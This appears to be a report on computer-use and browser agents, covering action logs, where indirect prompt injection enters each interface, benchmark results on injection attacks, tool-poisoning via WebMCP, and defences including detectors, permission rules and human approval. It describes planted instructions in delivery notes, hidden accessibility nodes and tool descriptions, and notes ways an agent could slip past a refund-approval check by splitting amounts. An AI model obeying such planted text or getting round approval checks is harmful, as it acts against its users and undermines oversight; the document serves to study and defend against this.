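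Text records can expose private data too. *PrivWeb* (2025) notes that a page's HTML may contain sensitive information that the page never displays. A stored DOM could therefore include a customer's phone number that neither the clerk nor the agent needed. Function calls usually expose less, unless a function returns the customer's whole record when the agent asked only for an order total.

Companies can limit what they keep, but this may make the log useless. Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation* lists three log settings in Copilot Studio: all data, data without screenshots, and minimal. For an agent that works by coordinates, removing the screenshots removes most of what a reader needs to understand its clicks.

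The settings may not remove every copy of the screenshots either. According to Microsoft's *Monitor computer use*, the agent's conversation transcripts include screenshots at every logging level. The same page says detailed logs are kept for seven days by default, with an option to keep them forever. With the default, the detailed log would be gone when a customer complained two weeks after the refund.

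### The fields each log needs

Some fields are useful under every interface. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists the user, the time, the session and the original request, along with the tool name, parameters and server for each tool call. *Agent Flight Recorder* adds who approved an action and what that person saw when approving it. The agent's closing summary should have its own field, so nobody mistakes it for evidence of what the agent's actions did.

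The remaining fields depend on how the agent works:

| Interface | Action | Context needed to read it | Evidence of the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function call | Function name and arguments, or the full text of a script | The tool's definition at the time | The returned record or error, and a comparison of the data before and after |
| Accessibility tree | Reference, with the control's role, name and row | The tree that the agent read | The tree afterwards, and a screenshot in case a label is wrong |
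| DOM | Selector or script, and the element it matched | The DOM just before the action | The DOM afterwards and the server's response |
| Pixel control | Coordinates, with the sizes of the image and the screen | The screenshot that the model saw, and another from just before the click | A screenshot after each action, and a record from the application itself where one exists |

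## Where hostile instructions can enter

A log that keeps everything the agent read may also contain text planted to mislead the agent. Suppose a customer writes a delivery note on order 1042 that is addressed to the shop's agent instead of its staff and tells the agent to refund three other orders too. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in content that an agent reads and meant to make the agent act against its user.

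The injection can work because a language model receives the clerk's request and the customer's note as one sequence of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Chrome's guidance for agent developers (2026) therefore warns that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model. It adds that researchers have repeatedly demonstrated injections against agents built on state-of-the-art models.

The injection surface, meaning all the places where an outsider can put text or images that the agent will read, depends on the interface. An agent that only calls `refund_order` may never receive the delivery note, while one that reads the whole order page will.

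### What the user can see and what only the agent receives

Some planted content appears on the screen, where a watching user could notice it. Other content reaches only the agent.

| Interface | Content the user can also see | Content that usually reaches only the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function calls | Results that the application also displays, such as a customer's note | Tool names, descriptions and schemas, error messages, extra fields in results |
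| Accessibility tree | Visible text and notifications | Labels that differ from the visible text, off-screen text, hidden nodes |
| DOM | Visible text | Closed dialogs, transparent or zero-sized elements, attributes |
| Pixel control | Posts, emails, pop-ups and advertisements | Text in almost the same color as its background, patterns too faint for people to notice |

A clerk who read the delivery note would find it odd. If the same words were in a hidden node, the clerk would see an ordinary order page and an agent that had started issuing refunds for no apparent reason.

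Screenshots leave less room for this kind of hiding, because the content has to be in the picture, but they don't rule it out. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang et al., 2026) shows a government form that looks normal until software reverses the contrast of its near-white areas, which reveals instructions to the agent. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma et al., 2026) describes advertisements and product pictures that look ordinary to people but steer an agent toward a particular click. Making these pictures is harder than typing a hidden label, because the method needs full access to the internals of the model under attack.

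Users may also miss content that they could see. For example, a clerk who delegates 400 orders to an agent will not read every delivery note.

Attackers also differ in how much of the page they control. A customer can fill in a note, an advertiser can supply a picture, and a company whose script runs on the page can rewrite all of it. Researchers who give the attacker more control will usually measure a higher attack success rate, which is the share of injection attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

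### Adding a tree to a screenshot

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) tested agents on a Linux desktop connected to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. In each test, the user asks for something ordinary, such as installing a program, and the agent looks for instructions on one of the sites. An attacker has added a demand to those instructions, such as to delete a file or send one to a stranger. The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, for example in a comment.

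Nine user tasks, 24 attacks and four variations in wording make 864 cases. The harness took each agent straight to the planted text and ran each case three times. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once.

The researchers ran the test with a screenshot alone and with a screenshot plus an accessibility tree. The table gives percentages. Operator is a web agent that OpenAI released in 2025. Its checks warn of suspected injections and ask the user to confirm critical actions.

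| Agent | Attack success, screenshot | Attack success, with tree | User's task done, screenshot | User's task done, with tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 54.2 | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4 | 33.0 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3 | 33.5 | 98.2 | 95.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2 | 16.4 | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9 | 38.7 | 96.2 | 84.4 |
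| Operator, checks ignored | 30.9 | 20.7 | – | – |
| Operator | 7.6 | 8.5 | 76.8 | 60.6 |

The tree lowered attack success for every agent except Operator with its checks on, which had little room to improve. But the agents also completed fewer of the user's tasks, and completion rates for the three built for computer use fell by 10 to 16 points. More attacks might therefore have failed because the agents were worse at using the computer, rather than better at resisting hostile instructions.

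A second measure helps separate these explanations. Liao and colleagues had a model judge whether each agent had tried to carry out the attack, even if it failed. GPT-4o tried in 92.5% of cases with a screenshot and 79.2% with a tree. When it tried, it succeeded about 72% of the time with a screenshot and 68% with a tree. The tree seems to have made GPT-4o less likely to try to follow the planted text, with little effect on its ability to do so. Most of the other agents show the same pattern. The computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception, because when it tried, it succeeded 42% of the time with a screenshot but only 28% with a tree.

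Liao and colleagues suggest that agents recognize an injection more easily when they receive it as text, but they did not test this directly. All the attacks were visible on the page, so the experiment didn't include the hidden text that a tree can add.

### Adding a screenshot to a tree

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead compared agents that read only the tree with agents that also received a screenshot. They planted persuasive text with a button or link in copies of six popular sites, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the button or link. In the main experiment, where six models read only the tree, attacks succeeded in 25% of 3,780 runs, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

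The comparison of views used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the calendar site. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with only a tree (8.7%) and 11 of 105 with a tree and a screenshot (10.5%). This difference is not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for adding the screenshot runs from a fall of about 6 percentage points in attack success to a rise of about 10. The agent was also not very capable, completing its own task in only 12.5% of runs with the tree and 8.6% with both.

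These results don't contradict those of *RedTeamCUA*. Adding a tree could help an agent that has only a screenshot, even if adding a screenshot does little for an agent that already has a tree.

In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) studied hidden text on Android phones by planting instructions in nine places, including notifications, web pages, calendar entries and contact notes. Most of the instructions told the agent to open the phone's settings, find its build number and report it, a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. They ran each combination of two agent programs (MobileRun and Mobile-Use) and two openly available models (Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6) five times.

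One attack used an application that displayed innocent text and exposed the instructions only in a hidden accessibility node. In MobileRun, the agents followed the hidden instructions in 16 of 20 runs when they read only the accessibility tree, and the total was the same when they also had a screenshot. To notice that the instructions were not on the screen, an agent would have had to deliberately compare the screenshot with the tree, and these agents apparently did not.

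Hidden text wasn't much more effective than visible text. With Gemma, MobileRun acted on the text in the hidden node in 95% of runs, instructions in a web page in 95%, and an extra item in a grocery list in 90%. Hiding the instructions helps the attacker mainly because the user doesn't see them.

Across all the attacks, the effect of adding screenshots depended on the model and on how MobileRun planned its actions. In one setup, success fell from 89% to 62%, and in another it rose from 85% to 90%. With five runs per combination, small differences could easily be due to chance.

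MobileRun can store guides for its planner on how to use particular applications. The most successful attack altered one of these guides instead of using the screen or the tree, and it worked in all 20 runs. Tool descriptions and skills play a similar role. An agent has good reason to trust such text, so it is useful to an attacker who can change it.

### One model in two kinds of agent

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built around copies of five kinds of website. The hostile instructions appeared in plain view, in pop-ups, chat messages or emails, but the researchers assumed that nobody was watching the agent. They tested Anthropic's computer-use agent, which worked from screenshots and could also use files and commands, and Browser Use, which combined page elements with images. The attacks' highest success rate on any site was 51% against Anthropic's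 agent and 100% against Browser Use.

It is tempting to conclude that screenshots are safer than page elements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in both agents, so its results allow a closer comparison (percentage of attacks that succeeded):

| Site | Anthropic's computer-use agent | Browser Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping | 31.7 | 100.0 |
| Hotel booking | 36.7 | 98.3 |
| News | 16.7 | 96.5 |
| Chat | 46.2 | 16.7 |
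| Email | 37.2 | 36.7 |

Browser Use did far worse on the first three sites, about the same on email and much better on chat. A simple difference between screenshots and page elements would not produce this pattern. Anthropic's agent included a layer of defenses that Browser Use lacked. The two agents also faced different attacks. Many attacks on the computer-use agent involved local files or commands, while those on Browser Use stayed within the browser.

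The user's request also affected how often the agent attempted the attacker's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 96.7% of cases when it had to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when it just had to summarize them. Replying to email normally involves sending a message, so a planted request to send one may not have seemed out of place.

### When incompetence looks like safety

An attack can fail because the agent isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. In Korgul and colleagues' test, attacks succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick 17% of the time and against Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20% of the time. Llama's slightly lower rate is weak evidence that it is safer, because it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 83% for Claude.

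Liao and colleagues ran into the same problem when they gave newer agents 50 of the most dangerous cases and let them find their own way to the planted text. Attacks succeeded in 25 of 50 runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 38 of 46 with Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model was about as easy to mislead, but it was much better at reaching the text and carrying out the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never reached the text in 15 runs, and in 7 more it tried to do what the attacker wanted and failed. Among runs that reached the text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed it in 32 of 35 (91%) and Opus 4.5 in 39 of 44 (89%).

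Claude Opus 4.6 did better. It reached the text in all 50 runs, recognized the attack in 25 and carried it out in the other 25. This 50% rate is not current or typical, because Opus 4.6 has since had several successors and the researchers chose these cases because they had worked so often before.

Details of the attack can matter more than the interface. On one email task, Korgul and colleagues planted matching pairs of buttons and links, and Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of the buttons but 9% of the links. On a calendar task, rewording the planted text to mention the user's request raised the attack's average success rate across six models from 3.3% to 18.6%. Reported rates also depend on how successes are counted. In *RedTeamCUA*, 66.2% of attacks on GPT-4o with screenshots succeeded in at least one of three runs, and 42.3% succeeded in all three.

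To find the safest interface, researchers would have to test the same model through each one, with the same user tasks and the same attackers, and report both how often it completed the user's task and how often it completed the attacker's. *RedTeamCUA* comes closest, but it compares only two views and does not include function calls.

### Is WebMCP safer than reading the page?

WebMCP is a proposal that lets a web page offer functions to an agent, so the agent no longer has to read the page. Chrome's overview of WebMCP (2026) promotes it as more reliable than clicking through a site but doesn't claim that it prevents injection.

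A narrow tool can limit the agent's exposure to hostile instructions. If `refund_order` returns only an order number, an amount and a status, the agent can issue the refund without reading reviews, advertisements or delivery notes. But a second tool that looks up the order might return the delivery note, and the agent would then receive any instructions the customer wrote there, just as it would from the order page.

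Tools also add text that an ordinary page doesn't have. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a Microsoft presentation (Huang, 2025), lists tool descriptions and tool outputs as routes for injection. Huang also assumes that agents may carry the user's identity, payment details and information from other sites. A malicious tool could therefore collect data that the page never had.

Poisoned descriptions are already a problem for tools that agents reach through MCP. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) tested seven MCP clients, the programs that connect a model to such tools, against four kinds of poisoned tool. Claude Desktop had strong protections, while the coding tool Cursor was highly susceptible to several of the attacks. Both use the same protocol, so protection depends a lot on the client.

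*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more powerful attacker, who has compromised a script that the page loads, such as one from an advertising company. WebMCP's default restriction on frames from other sites doesn't stop this attacker, because the browser treats the script as part of the page.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, including an online purchase and a driver update. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker. The table shows averages for the three models, in percent.

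| What the malicious script did | Attack success | User's task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed a real tool and took its name | 94 | 18 |
| Registered the name before the real tool could | 100 | 17 |
| Described its tool as a required step | 59 | 81 |
| Put the same kind of claim in a very long description | 36 | 85 |
| Combined control of the tool list with a misleading description | 61 | 85 |

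Taking over a real tool worked almost every time, but the user's task usually failed, which might alert someone. Attacks that relied on tool descriptions worked less often but were harder to notice, because the agent usually still finished the task. Claude never called the tool with the very long description, while Gemini called it in 72% of runs.

In a separate test, the first attack always worked when the script replaced the tool before the agent started, and never worked once the agent had requested the list of tools.

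A page can also mark a tool as read-only to indicate that it changes nothing. When the researchers added this mark to a malicious tool with a neutral description, agents called the tool in 87% of runs on average, compared with none without it. According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, Chrome advises agents to assume that a tool can change things unless it is explicitly marked read-only. This advice is sensible for honest sites, but a malicious page can mark any tool as read-only.

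This evidence does not show that WebMCP is more dangerous than reading the page. A compromised script can also change the DOM and the screen, and the study did not test agents that read those. WebMCP is probably safer when the attacker is a customer who can only write a delivery note, provided its tools return little free text, but the evidence gives no reason to expect it to be safer against a malicious script.

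Browsers could prevent some of these attacks. In *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), the same researchers added a layer that gives each script a secret credential for the tools it registers. Only a script with a tool's credential can remove or replace that tool. The success rate of attacks that remove or replace tools fell from 100% to 0%. The credential doesn't help if a malicious script registers a tool's name first, because that script then holds the credential. The browser also can't show the agent which of the page's scripts registered a tool.

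### Limiting and filtering text

With function calls, developers can restrict the form of the results. An attacker can't fit an instruction into a whole number or into a status that must be "completed" or "failed". If a tool has to return text written by outsiders, Chrome's guidance for tool developers (2026) recommends attaching WebMCP's `untrustedContentHint`. The agent's harness can then separate that text from the rest or scan it. The hint protects against a malicious customer but not against a malicious site, which can leave it out.

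When an agent reads a tree or the DOM, its harness can discard elements that aren't visible, as Browser Use does. But removing every label that isn't on the screen would leave many icon buttons without names. A filter for hidden text also wouldn't remove the delivery note, which is visible.

Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend recording which application each piece of text came from and whether the user could see it. The harness could then prevent text in a contact's notes from causing an agent to open the phone's settings. They have not tested this.

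Another approach is to scan the text for instructions. Liao and colleagues tried this on 50 of their most successful attacks. PromptGuard 2, a small model trained to recognize attacks, detected none of them in the accessibility trees. PromptArmor, which uses a general model to look for injections, detected 8% to 28% in the trees and 2% to 30% in screenshots, depending on the model. GPT-4o did better with screenshots and GPT-4.1 with trees, so text did not consistently make detection easier. The planted instructions looked like ordinary installation steps, which probably made them hard to detect.

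Warning the agent about injections helps only sometimes. In *RedTeamCUA*, a warning reduced the attacks' success rate by nearly half, but the rate remained around 50% for two of the agents. In *VPI-Bench*, a similar warning had no consistent effect.

Giving the agent less to do can make attacks less likely to succeed. When Liao and colleagues tested the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attacks succeeded in 47.5% of cases if the user gave it a general request to find instructions for a task and act on them, but never if it only had to find the instructions and leave the user to carry them out. With GPT-4o, 37% of attacks still succeeded when it only had to look something up.

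### Detecting attacks in screenshots

A harness that has only screenshots can't look for hidden elements and must extract text before scanning it. SnapGuard, the detector by Du and colleagues, does this in about 1.8 seconds per image on an ordinary processor.

It first measures how much edge sharpness varies across the image, because the researchers found that manipulated images tend to vary less. It then reads the text twice, once from the original and once with the near-white areas inverted, which can expose faint words. Finally, it searches the text for patterns such as requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link, or attempts to override earlier instructions.

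In a test with 2,185 malicious images and 948 harmless ones, SnapGuard caught an average of 66% of attacks and raised false alarms on 9% of harmless images. GPT-4o, when asked to look for attacks, caught 55% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds per image. SnapGuard caught over 80% of the attacks from *VPI-Bench*, where the instructions are clearly visible, but only 13% of attacks that used altered product pictures within a full screenshot.

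SnapGuard's false alarms are a practical problem. It flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, not counting other images with text. If each of 20 screenshots in a task had an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, about 95% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one. The real share would be lower because successive screenshots often show the same page, but a harness that stopped at every alarm would still interrupt much legitimate work. The test also used existing attacks, and an attacker who knew how SnapGuard worked could try to avoid the patterns it detects.

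Other detectors examine the model's internal activity instead of the image. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) show in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* that these detectors' scores can be misleading. They trained a simple detector on the internal activity of a small vision model as it processed web pages with and without a malicious banner. The detector reached an AUC of 0.998, meaning that a randomly chosen attack had a 99.8% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean page.

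The researchers then replaced the malicious words with gibberish, keeping the banner's size, color and position. The detector could not reliably tell the two banners apart, so it may have learned mainly to notice that a banner was there. A harness that relied on such a detector might block every page with a cookie notice. The test of attacks hidden in text had a similar flaw. A formula using four basic measurements, including how much longer the planted text had made the input, separated attacked pages from clean ones perfectly and did better than the detector. The results are quite uncertain because the test set had only 20 attacked pages of each kind, but the controls are easy to add to other tests.

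### Planning before reading

Filters and detectors try to recognize hostile text. Another kind of defense limits what the text can do even if nobody recognizes it.

*WebMCP-Phalanx* divides the work between two models. The first inspects tool descriptions and results for injections but can't call tools. Text that passes goes to the second model, which can. The inspector blocked all 80 attacks in tool descriptions and 78 of 80 in tool results. The other two succeeded because a malicious tool's name was enough to make the second model call it before the inspection finished. Lee and colleagues propose holding every call until the inspector has checked all the text that describes the tools. Even then, anything the inspector wrongly approves reaches the second model.

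CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. That model reads only the user's request and writes a program. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, a second model, which has no tools, extracts it. The harness runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

For the refund, the planner would write a program that looks up order 1042 and refunds $30. The delivery note can't add a refund for another order, because the planner never reads the note and the program has no such step. The note could still do harm if the clerk had said "refund whatever the customer is asking for", since the amount would then come from the customer's text. To prevent this, the harness could require a clerk's approval for amounts taken from untrusted text.

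This design suits function calls, where the planner can name each operation and its arguments in advance. It is harder to use with a screen, because an agent can't know where to click before it has looked. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2026) adapt it in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* by having the planner write the whole plan first, with branches for what the screen might show. Another model then looks at the screen to find the controls and decide which branch applies.

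An attacker who can change the screen may still influence that choice. Suppose the plan says to submit the refund again if an error message appears. A fake error message in an advertisement could then make the agent refund the order twice, without adding a step to the plan.

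## Approval before an action and human review after it

If a clerk has to approve every refund, a fake error message alone can't make the agent refund an order twice, but the clerk still has to notice that the second request is a repeat. The interface affects how much an approval request can show the clerk and whether a program can pick out the refunds that need approval.

### What a rule can check before the act

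Suppose the shop wants a clerk to approve any refund above $50. With function calls, the harness can apply this rule before it sends anything:

```python
if call.name == "refund_order" and call.arguments["amount"] > 50:
    ask_clerk(call)
```

This check needs no judgment and gives the same answer every time, but an agent can get around it. An agent that splits an $80 refund into two of $40 passes the check both times, so the rule should apply to the total refunded on the order. An agent that can also run database queries or its own scripts could issue a refund without calling `refund_order`.

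An agent that uses an accessibility tree or the DOM fills in a form, so no single action contains both the operation and the amount. When the agent clicks "Confirm refund", the harness can look up the button's name and read the amount box. This works if the labels are right and the page submits the amount shown in the box, but a redesign of the page can break it.

With pixel control, the harness receives only a request to click at a position such as (960, 640). It has to infer from the last screenshot that the click will confirm a refund and how large the refund is. Text recognition or a second model could do this, but either might read $80 as $30. The agent might also press Enter instead of clicking the button, which a check on clicks alone would miss. Pausing for approval before every click and key press would miss nothing, but most of the pauses would be for harmless actions.

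*Computer-Use Agents*, a chapter of an online book, explains why a screen agent is harder to restrict than a coding agent. A coding agent has separate tools for writing a file or installing a package, so a developer can forbid one and allow the other. A screen agent has tools such as click and type, which together can do anything the applications on the screen can do. The model therefore has to limit itself based on what it sees, which the chapter describes as a much weaker guarantee than blocking a tool.

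The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by enforcing the limit on its own server. If the agent signs in with an account that can't refund more than $50 per order, the server refuses a larger refund whether the request came from a function call or a mouse click. This only works if the application supports such limits, and the shop's old stock program may not. A limit on the amount also wouldn't stop a $30 refund to the wrong customer.

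### Permission by function, website and application

Permission by function is the most precise. The shop could let the agent look up orders freely, require approval for refunds, and forbid it from deleting customer records. These limits work only if the agent has no other way to do the same things, such as a button on the admin page.

Permissions can be set by website under any interface, because the browser has the page's address even when the agent sees only a screenshot. OpenAI advises developers to list the domains and actions an agent may use and block everything else. Anthropic says its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, comes with blocklists for certain kinds of high-risk site. But permission for a website covers everything on it. If the shop's admin site has orders, refunds and staff accounts at one address, an agent allowed to read orders there can also reach the refund and staff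 account pages.

Permission by application serves the same purpose on a desktop. A harness might let the agent use the spreadsheet program but not the mail program, so it couldn't email a customer by accident. Allowing a browser grants much broader access, since the agent can then reach every site where the user has signed in. With pixel control, the harness would also have to check which window is in front before each click, because a chat window might open over the spreadsheet just before the click lands.

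### When current products ask

OpenAI's guide sorts risky actions into three levels:

- The user has to take over for the last step of changing a password, or to get past a browser's security warning.
- The agent has to ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, changes someone's access or confirms a payment.
- The user's original request can be enough permission for logging in to a site, uploading a file or renaming one.

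A refund is a financial transaction, so the agent would ask the clerk for approval even if the clerk had requested that exact refund. The agent may have opened order 1043 by mistake, and asking lets the clerk catch the error. The guide also advises the agent to do all the safe work before asking, then explain the action and its risk. The agent can group several risky actions into one request, such as a list of 30 refunds, if they are imminent and well defined.

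Typing sensitive data into a form counts as sending it, because some pages save or transmit each character as the user enters it. The agent therefore has to ask before it types.

OpenAI supplies much of this policy as text that developers can add to the agent's instructions. The agent then pauses for approval only when the model judges it necessary, and that judgment may be wrong. To enforce the pause itself, a harness would have to inspect each batch of actions before running it and recognize from coordinates that, for example, one of the clicks confirms a payment.

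According to Chrome, WebMCP's labels for consequential and read-only tools help the agent or browser decide when to ask the user. A tool can also ask for the user's input while it runs, for example by opening a confirmation box. An April 2026 copy of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft included this feature but did not yet define how it should work.

agent-browser, a program through which agents control a browser, does not trust a page's marks, since a malicious page can set them falsely. A page can't use a read-only mark to avoid confirmation, and the agent should not accept a page's claim that the user has already consented. The program that runs the agent applies its own confirmation policy instead.

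*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a research system for supervising computer-use agents. The user can edit the agent's plan before it starts, watch the browser live and take control of it at any time. The system also asks for approval before any irreversible action. Some people who tried it wanted a choice besides accepting or rejecting the proposed action, such as telling the agent to do something else.

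Claude in Chrome has three modes, according to Anthropic's permissions guide. In the manual mode, the agent asks before each action. In the automatic mode, it checks each action for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe and sometimes asks the user. In the third mode, it acts without asking or checking. The automatic check has access to the latest screenshot. It probably needs this because a click's coordinates give little information on their own.

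The agent can also propose a plan. Once the user approves it, the agent follows it independently, but still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file and needs permission to depart from the plan. Anthropic prohibits some actions altogether, including making purchases and creating accounts.

Approving a plan and approving a step catch different mistakes. A clerk who approves the plan "refund every order that the storm delayed" can object to the policy, but won't see that the agent later typed $300 instead of $30. Zhu and Cai make the same point about errors in a call's arguments. But a clerk who approves refunds one at a time may never notice that the agent used the wrong week's list.

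*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends both approval before an action and human review after it, along with a way to interrupt the agent, explanations of its actions and a preference for reversible actions. The shop could apply that preference by holding each refund for an hour, which would give a clerk time to cancel a mistake without having to approve every refund.

### Approval fatigue

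People who receive many requests for approval tend to stop reading them. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic mode the default on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a program called a classifier reviews each command in place of the user and labels it safe or dangerous.

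Users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reader would have approved them too.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more informative. The blog Hyrax reports that testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may come from differences between short and long sessions, but even the early rate is low.

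These results call for caution because Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people leave it running for longer. A high catch rate also doesn't show how many harmless commands a classifier would block. But neither caveat easily explains the human testers' catch rate of 13.6%, which matters for the choice of interface. A shell command is exact text, displayed in full before it runs, so showing people precisely what an agent proposes to do is clearly not enough to make them catch dangerous actions. Commands can be hard to read, however, and people might do better with a request to refund $30 on order 1042.

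Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. Another possible explanation, compatible with the first, is that people reject a plan whenever they would prefer a different approach but seldom have a reason to object to a single command.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user about once every five sessions. But the pattern would not match a script that deleted the same folder, and no such pattern exists for mouse clicks.

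A harness can also group requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together, so the user can compare related actions. If 29 of 30 proposed refunds are for $30 and one is for $300, the $300 refund is easier to notice in a list than as the 17th of 30 separate requests. With function calls, the harness can build this list from the calls before it sends any of them. An agent that works on the screen would have to write the list first and then carry it out correctly.

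Sandboxes offer a third approach, because an agent that can't reach anything valuable needs little approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability. They also don't help with tasks like issuing a refund, which has to change something outside the sandbox.

### What people missed in Magentic-UI

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find an agent's mistakes, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who already knew about AI agents.

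In the first study, each person gave Magentic-UI three tasks to do at the same time. They could watch the browser, read a text log of each step and look through screenshots. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got these results:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 9 | 1 |
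| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The one failure with the pizza illustrates why a log needs evidence of an action's effect. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

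In six attempts at the aquarium passes task, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because of a question from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

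Participants found the log long and repetitive. Many checked only the final answer, or looked further only if something seemed odd. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Shorter records of the agent's work

The second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" display gave a written explanation with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. The full log remained available. Participants saw finished tasks and decided whether each answer was correct.

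| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may encourage this, because it shows that the agent visited a sensible website but not that it misread the page. However, each display had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Eight of the participants had also taken part in the first study.

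The third study was better controlled, with 12 new participants and tasks balanced between two displays. One was Magentic-UI's ordinary log with screenshots. The other added a specification whose requirements and assumptions linked to the relevant text and highlighted parts of the screenshots. Each participant judged two right and two wrong answers with each display.

People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary log. The difference was about two thirds as large as the typical spread between individual times (Hedges' g = −0.65). With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, so even this gain is uncertain.

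Accuracy hardly changed. People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary log and 37 of 48 with the new display (g = 0.18). The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The small improvement came entirely from right answers, because people wrongly rejected two of them with the ordinary log and none with the new display.

They were also more confident when they missed an error, with average confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7 (g = 0.85). The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers created them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. A display that checked the requirements against independent evidence might have done better.

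Participants could also use a browser during the test, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several acknowledged that few people would spend four minutes checking an answer in ordinary work.

### Errors that don't announce themselves

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who did Python programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly broken or silently wrong, meaning it contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. The researchers recorded participants' clicks, typing, gaze and heart activity.

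Participants readily identified the broken code but often missed the silent mistakes while feeling highly confident. Looking busy was a poor sign of careful review, because some participants ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the mistakes, and others saw evidence of them but misread it.

In interviews with 12 other people, the same researchers heard that repeated success made checking seem less worthwhile. One person became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Another described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked.

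An interface's design can affect whether people notice mistakes. A refund function that returns "completed" when it has changed nothing hides the failure from both the agent and the clerk. If it returned an error such as "0 refunds issued", even an inattentive clerk might notice. A confirmation page that displayed the amount in large type could also help someone watching the screen notice a mistake.

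### Comparing ways to supervise an agent

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest experiment on computer-use agents. In it, 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person had to be involved.

The strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on whether they corrected the ones they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people did not get better at intervening to the same degree. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that their judgment was needed. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

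This result supports having a person approve plans to prevent mistakes, but it gives less reason to rely on that person to catch the mistakes that remain. It also fits the interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), where some software practitioners said they skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention.

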